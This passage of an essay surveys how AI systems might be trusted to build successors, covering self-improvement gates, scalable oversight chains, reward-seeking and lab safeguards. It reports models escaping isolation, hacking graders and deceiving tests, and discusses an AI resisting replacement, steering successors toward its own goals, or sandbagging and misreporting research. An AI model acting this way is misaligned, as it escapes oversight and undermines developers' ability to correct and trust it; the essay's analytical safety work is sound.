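The process also cannot continue forever if the evidence from a single test can never favour "better" over "no better" by more than a factor C. Even a real improvement then passes the kth test with probability at most Cαₖ, so the expected number of accepted updates over all time is at most Cδ. Wu and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which implies that the system will almost certainly stop accepting updates eventually. The ladder of theories also ends after finitely many handovers, for different reasons, but a tester can avoid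 the limit on updates by collecting ever more evidence for each one.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes the standard so that more updates can pass. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that are seriously worse, which lets the gate take more risks as it accepts more updates. In the paper's experiments, agents built on two language models modified their own prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. When the gate accepted any update with a higher validation score, 45.59 per cent of accepted updates did not improve performance on held-out tasks. With the new gate, the figure was 2.78 per cent. Two versions of Wu and colleagues' stricter method were very safe but almost useless, because they accepted only three updates in all the runs.

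The simple gate did so badly partly because it reused the same 200 validation tasks. An update can do well on those tasks by luck, and later updates then build on it. In one setting, performance rose 7.87 percentage points with the simple gate and 11.58 with the statistical gate, even though the simple gate accepted far more of the real improvements.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues allow up to 30 per cent of accepted updates to be seriously worse, and they count an update as seriously worse only if it loses at least 10 percentage points. Ten updates that each lost five points would lower the agent's score by 50 points without violating the guarantee. The proof also assumes a known limit on how much reusing tasks inflates the scores, but Gao and colleagues give no way to work out that limit from data.

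### Why no automatic gate recognises every improvement

These methods estimate an average score on tasks that end. Moser and colleagues study the case where quality depends on everything a program might eventually do. They prove that no gate can then accept every real improvement and nothing else, because a candidate could run the gate on itself and do the opposite of what the verdict implies.

A searcher that has to find only one improvement, rather than judge every candidate, can still fail. It reads a list of proposals, and possibly the code that generates the list, and must return an improvement if the list contains any. Moser and colleagues construct a list on which it fails. Every proposal is worthless except possibly the first, which runs the searcher to check whether the searcher will choose it. If so, the proposal outputs 0 and is worthless. If not, it outputs 1, and the searcher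 has missed the only improvement.

Adding randomness to the gate does not avoid the theorem. If a gate makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time, an ordinary program could run through every possible sequence of choices and take the majority verdict, which would make it a gate that the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to build the candidate that the gate misjudges, but that candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from what it accepts and rejects. The theorem does not cover a gate that asks a person, because a person is not a program of the kind it describes, so it leaves open whether people would do any better.

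Certification becomes possible again when the gate tries a limited number of proposals for a limited time each. The self-referring candidate no longer prevents certification, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That search takes longer than any candidate is allowed, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The time limit also allows Moser and colleagues' misleading chain of updates. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first agent solves all of them, but too slowly for the test. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast on one more task and unable to do another. After five updates the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though the gate assessed the measured score correctly every time and nobody tried to deceive it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

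### Treating a language model as a formal theory

Several papers from 2026 apply theorems about self-reference directly to language models. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) uses Löb's theorem. It represents a generative system as a class of probability models, a procedure for producing outputs, and a reasoning theory T. If T is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and contains enough arithmetic, it cannot prove its own reflection schema.

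This is true of T, but it is hard to say what T would be in an actual language model. If we count everything the model might write as a theorem, T is almost certainly inconsistent, since a model can assert a statement in one conversation and deny it in another. We could instead count only the proofs that pass a checker such as Lean, but then the theorem is about Lean's logic, not about how the model found the proofs.

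Majumdar also concludes that a system cannot solve a task if T can neither prove nor refute the corresponding sentence. This doesn't follow from the paper's assumptions. They imply that the system solves every task whose sentence T proves or refutes, but they don't rule out that it solves other tasks, for example by giving a correct answer without a proof.

The result about diminishing returns follows, without Löb's theorem, from the assumption that each system solves every task its predecessor solved. The share of tasks solved then cannot fall, and since it cannot exceed 100 per cent, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The result does not establish when this happens, so it is compatible with a rise from 1 to 99 per cent in the next generation. It also assumes that the successor keeps its predecessor's abilities, which is what a predecessor deciding on a handover needs to find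 out.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies a result like Gödel's to a language model at a fixed moment. If the model is coherent and expressive enough, there is a sentence about itself that it cannot derive. To show that a model is expressive enough, the paper notes that the model could in principle output the code for any statement in its language. But outputting a statement is different from deriving it by rules, and the theorem is about derivation.

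Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, are more careful about this step. They use Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that programs can refer to their own code, to construct a program that simulates and modifies itself. They argue that current language models lack the full self-access this requires, but they say this is an assessment of how the models are built and does not follow from the theorem alone.

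Applying Löb's theorem to a language model requires identifying a kind of acceptance in the model that satisfies the three provability conditions. For example, the model would have to accept the logical consequences of what it accepts, and these papers give no evidence that any model does.

### Whether the obstacle matters for systems that learn

Critics of the early research have long argued that the Löbian obstacle arises only because agents are modelled as theorem provers. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked twelve anonymous experts to review papers from MIRI. One reviewer expected future agents to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. Another thought the problem would probably not arise for reasoners that judge their own reliability using probabilities and the kinds of evidence people use.

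Soares largely agreed with the second reviewer, noting that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But Soares denied that rules of thumb solve the problem, arguing that if they approximate a method that fails when it reasons about itself, they will probably fail too. A reviewer also suggested adding enough reflection axioms to cover any finite number of handovers. Soares replied that this would treat only a symptom, and that the obstacle was interesting as a sign of how poorly researchers understood abstract reasoning.

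In a debate with Benja Fallenstein, Steinhardt further argued that an agent does not have to judge every possible rewrite, because it can choose rewrites that are easy to check. It might divide the states of the world into finitely many groups, list every possible move between groups, and have a computer verify that none leads to disaster. Or it could require a proof of safety with each rewrite. Steinhardt wanted to see a concrete system that ran into the obstacle, and thought that experience with software verification suggested systems would not.

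Fallenstein answered that MIRI's research had started by requiring a proof with each rewrite, and that this requirement leads to the Löbian obstacle. Checking each rewrite in detail does not solve this obstacle when the first agent has to consider the millionth. The millionth may use principles that the first cannot understand, so the first can rely only on general reasons to think that each agent will build a safe successor.

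Fallenstein also argued that a system that modifies itself many times must be very sure of each change. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain might try to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. If it relied on careful human reasoning, it might be right about almost every change and still accept one that ruins the rest. Fallenstein thought that formal proof was the only known way to be sure enough, but could not describe a realistic self-modifying system that runs into the obstacle, and conceded that ordinary human reasoning does not.

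To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a billion changes, the average risk per change must be below about one in 100 billion. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure for a single change would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. This calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, but Wu and colleagues point out that a developer can often restore an earlier version, though this does not recover the resources already spent or the opportunities missed. Proof does not guarantee such low risks either. If the agent's description of the grid omits a faulty sensor, every proof based on that description has the same flaw, even if the proof is valid.

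The critics were right that systems can improve themselves without proving anything about their successors, as the hyperagents do. They were also right that the obstacle in its exact form depends on proof, since Löb's theorem fails for the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues. But self-reference still causes problems in other settings. A logical inductor cannot fully trust its later self about a sentence that mentions its own future probability. The candidate that defeats Moser and colleagues' gate also does not depend on proofs.

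## Handing work from one model generation to the next

AI companies already give their current models much of the work of building the next ones. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code rather than their quality.

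Claude also runs experiments. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

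Models also do part of the judging. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. A Claude model that saw only the work up to that point suggested a next step, and a second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. When Mythos Preview made the suggestion, the second Claude preferred it 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic picked moments where the researcher could have done better, so the figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement in general. The judge may also have the same blind spots as the model it is judging.

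METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

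### Who decides to rely on the new model

In the formal work, the predecessor decides whether to trust its successor. At AI companies, people make that decision, but the predecessor has written much of the code, run many of the experiments and produced some of the evidence. The people deciding therefore have to trust both the new model and the older one that helped assess it.

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026)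 reported that OpenAI was revising the framework.

A new model can start helping to build its successor as soon as staff have access to it, which may be long before its release. Rules that apply only to releases would not cover this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed outside the company, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model circumventing oversight.

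### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Developers can no longer assume that people will be able to grade everything a new model does. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the successor. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the small model on questions with correct answers, then record its answers to new questions, including its mistakes.
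2. Train the large model on those recorded answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

where the student is the model from step 2 and the ceiling is the score of the model from step 3. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

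Large students often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks. In one case, a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, even when it disagreed with its supervisor, raised the share recovered to nearly 80 per cent. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Ordinary training recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap in predicting which of two replies people would prefer, the task closest to chatbot training.

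A student can outdo its teacher because it already knows a great deal from its earlier training, and the weak labels mostly tell it which of its abilities to use. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur made part of this precise in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). For tasks where a model predicts a number and squared error measures its mistakes, they proved that

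student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student differs from the supervisor by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The proof assumes that the student can represent the correct answers, that it can learn any average of two functions it can learn separately, and that training finds the best available fit to the supervisor's labels. Geometrically, the student moves from the labels to the nearest point in a convex set that contains the truth, and such a move always brings it closer to the truth.

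The student does not improve on the supervisor if it can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, because the disagreement between them is then zero, and so is the guaranteed gain. This is a serious possibility when the supervisors are people, because their mistakes often follow patterns that a model trained on human writing has seen many times. Burns and colleagues named this possibility as one of the main differences between their experiment and the real problem.

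A later approach removes the supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model label the data itself by searching for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On tests of mathematical checking and truthfulness, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones. But the method can only find distinctions that are already salient to the model, so it cannot teach the model a standard that only its developers know.

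In April 2026 Anthropic gave the weak-supervision problem to Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Two human researchers had recovered about 23 per cent of the gap between the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the supervisor scored 60 per cent and the ceiling were 90, the student would score about 67 with the humans' result and about 89 with the agents'.

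People chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. A more basic problem is that calculating the gap requires correct answers, which the experimenters had but withheld. If nobody could check a successor's answers, nobody could measure the gap or tell a method that recovers 97 per cent of it from one that recovers 23 per cent.

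### Chains in which each model oversees the next

People could oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee another, and so on, instead of supervising a much stronger model directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight. At each step, a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which becomes the trusted overseer in the next step.

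"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between an overseeing model and the model it oversees, and rates each on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to predict results. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent of the points. Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each oversight game. The game rating rises with the general rating, but it is flat for models too weak to play the game at all and for models so strong that further ability makes no difference.

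With a general gap of 400 points, nested oversight succeeded at the following rates in four games:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about finding deliberate flaws in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further when the system being overseen is stronger. Debate has the highest rate, which fits the hope that having models argue against each other helps a weaker judge. But it still fails almost half the time, which would be a poor basis for a handover and unacceptable for an electricity grid.

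A simplified calculation shows when extra links help. Suppose every link has to succeed, the links are independent, and the rules of the game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 rating points in each link. If the total gap is 400 points, a single link succeeds half the time. Two links of 200 points each both succeed 58 per cent of the time, because each is easier. The success rate is 56 per cent with three links and only 31 per cent with ten, since every link adds another chance of failure. If the total gap is 800 points, the highest success rate that any number of links can give is about 33 per cent. If the overseer has no advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two links lowers the success rate from 9 to 6 per cent. Engels and colleagues also find that there is a best number of levels, which they derive from the ratings in each game.

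The chain resembles the finite ladder of theories, in which each theory proves that the one below it is sound. Both start with a system that somebody trusts for other reasons and replace one difficult handover with several smaller ones.

But on the ladder, trust passes down to weaker theories, whereas in an oversight chain it has to pass up to more capable models. The ladder also loses no certainty between rungs. If the theory on rung seven is sound, so are all those below it, and it can prove each of them sound before the first handover. The first overseer in a chain has no such guarantee about the third model. It has to rely on the second model's judgment, and each link lowers the chance that the whole chain has worked.

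Failure also spreads differently. An untrusted model that deceives its overseer becomes the overseer of the next model, and may approve a successor that shares its aims. Later links in the chain then provide no protection against the earlier mistake. This can't happen on the ladder of theories, because a theory has no aims and cannot hide its axioms.

### Why goals are the main doubt

Most of the theorems about trust assume that predecessor and successor have the same goals, which is the assumption most in doubt for trained models. Developers can check a model's proofs with a tool like Lean, but they have no comparable way to check its goals, and training does not always produce the goals they intended.

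In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. These behaviours are the same only where the grader gives high scores to what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often. This result comes from one run, and safety training might have reduced the effect, but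 it suggests that the training that makes a model more capable can also make it more inclined to seek a high score.

A model that behaves well because it believes a grader is watching is hard to assess by testing. A good result shows how it behaves in front of graders, but the developers want to know how it will behave when nobody is scoring it. Better reasoning does not help them, because a stronger model may just be better at working out what the grader is looking for.

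In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. The agents reasoned well enough to get through several defences, but their purpose had gone wrong.

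OpenAI has also held back a model for similar reasons. In September 2026, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The tests detected faults in this case, but they cannot show how many similar faults they miss.

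Because goals can differ in this way, a developer could totally trust a successor's estimates and still be right not to let it choose.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must examine both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

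During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors everything they produce. It therefore does not need to trust the models at the stage when it has least reason to. The company still has to trust the isolation, which it tests by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This test again relies on current models, so a failed attempt shows only that they could not escape, and a successor might find a way they missed.

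On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on a search task exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. A central control system can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time someone takes to decide to give the order.

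Internal deployment lets staff use the model outside this isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests whether the model evades restrictions, replays records of real programming work to see how the model would behave, and checks how easily people can monitor it. A model that writes down an intention to cheat while it reasons is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing anything. These checks test the successor itself and have the same limits as other tests. Once staff use the model, an automatic reviewer also checks some of its conclusions one by one, by examining risky actions, which it can send back to the employee.

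Staff use also gives the model a track record, which can reveal faults that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work on long tasks failed in new ways during limited use inside the company, and that the existing evaluations had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. This case is a good argument for a stage of internal use between research and release. It is also a reason to be cautious about the tests, because the model had already passed them when staff began to use it.

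Before release, OpenAI runs further evaluations and re-examines warnings from the internal stage, and outsiders test the most capable models. After release, it also investigates suspicious use across many accounts. OpenAI has separately invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Independent assessors have less reason than the company to approve a model that is ready to earn money, but they have to use the same kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses whether results carry over to real use, and whether a model can recognise when it is being tested.

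A safety case would bring all this evidence together in a structured argument, supported at each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power regulators already ask for such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. For now, it treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

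A safety case could include a proof, for example that one piece of isolation software has no fault of a certain kind. But most steps in the case would rest on tests and past behaviour, and somebody would have to judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) expects disputes over such judgements to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland still thinks that governments should be able to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

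### Waiting before the new model helps to build another

Under a trial rule announced on 30 November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits of this kind as one of five principles for legislation. He suggests a longer legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

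The rule bars Anthropic from using the model to build a successor for two weeks, but its wording allows Anthropic to use the model for safety research or ordinary products during that time. A delay is not evidence that a model is safe, so any justification the rule offers has to come from what people do with the time. They can run more tests and watch the model in other work, but they cannot observe how it behaves when it builds a successor, and good behavior in other tasks may not carry over.

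Lifland reports a model of what would happen if developers kept a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland considers the short wait worth having, partly as practice for a longer one.

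Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate us from a model that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to give up the project, whatever its competitors do. Amodei had already argued that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

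The company has also put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. This condition is better than a fixed wait because it makes the next step depend on what people have found out.

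### When to rely on AI for alignment research

The companies hope that AI will also help solve the problem of trusting AI. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) asks how people could evaluate such help. They can look at the output, as a referee looks at a paper, or at the process that produced it, for instance by testing the model's honesty or examining its internal workings. They have to know more about the process when they can tell less from the output.

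Carlsmith separates experimental work on alignment from conceptual work. An experiment on weak supervision produces a number that others can reproduce. An argument that a certain training method will still work on a far more capable model can't be checked this way, and human experts disagree about such arguments. A deceptive model could do more damage in conceptual work. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using its results, such as better methods of oversight, to decide how far to trust AI on the conceptual questions.

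The Claude agents that worked on weak supervision fit the first half of this plan because they had a clear score to raise and people could verify it. They are much weaker evidence for the second half. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with the help companies expect from their models.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a more complete handover, in which AI systems would do nearly all the work of building aligned successors, manage other risks and make strategic decisions. Greenblatt expects people will eventually find it too burdensome to keep checking everything, and that restrictions will stop working on sufficiently capable systems. It would then be safest to defer to AI systems that are only just capable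 enough for the work.

A more capable system is a better researcher, but people can verify less of what it does, and it would be better at hiding bad intentions. If a system is only just capable enough to do the research, its work is still close enough to human work for tests and a track record to be useful evidence. Because these systems would have to decide whether to trust their successors, their developers would need evidence of good judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check, which is much harder to collect than evidence of programming skill.

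### What models should do when they train other models

Developers have begun to tell their models how to behave when helping to develop AI. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should shape other models only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it works for. It should not push a new model towards its own view of what training ought to achieve, or try to preserve its own traits. When it evaluates other models, including its copies and successors, it should show them no special leniency. It should also keep its work, and the models it helps to build, understandable to people.

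The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, had a more general rule that models were not to adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation, beyond their instructions.

Under such guidance, people make the decision about a successor, and the predecessor should do its work honestly. But the guidance only describes what the developers want. A model that had learned to produce whatever its grader rewards might follow it only where it expected its work to be checked.

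Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI system might have its own reasons to refuse to build a stronger successor or make itself stronger. People fear a more intelligent AI because its goals might conflict with theirs, and the AI system would face the same danger. If it had not solved the alignment problem, the successor might work against its goals or get rid of it. Salib concludes that AI systems able to improve themselves could recognise this risk, and that runaway self-improvement is less likely than many people assume.

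Like the work on the Löbian obstacle, the argument starts from the premise that an AI should not build a successor it cannot justify trusting. But some improvements carry little risk of producing an untrustworthy successor, because a model that runs on faster hardware or gets more time to think keeps its goals. An AI might also find it easier to pass on its goals than people do, since it could copy them or study itself in ways that nobody can study a human brain.

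Competition weakens the argument further. Suppose an AI values its present situation at 60 and a successor that shares its goals at 100, and expects nothing from one that does not. Left alone, it should build a successor only if the chance of shared goals is above 60 per cent. Now suppose that people will build a successor without its help with probability 90 per cent, and that this one would have only a 30 per cent chance of sharing its goals. Refusing is then worth

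0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 33

so it should take part as soon as its help raises the chance of shared goals above 33 per cent. Today's models are in roughly this position, because their developers replace them every few months whatever they do. An AI that reasoned in this way would have a motive to give the successor its own goals, which is what Anthropic's guidance forbids.

Salib's argument also assumes an AI that cares about what happens after its current task. A model that wants only a high score from its present grader loses nothing if its successor wants something else, so it will build such a successor if the grader rewards doing so. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the company's account of this work mentions no refusals. That may be because Claude has no lasting goals to protect, accepts its instructions, or does not see current successors as a threat.

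An AI that did object might not refuse openly. It could work badly on purpose, or falsely report that a promising method had failed. This would be worse for its developers than a refusal, because they would keep relying on its results.
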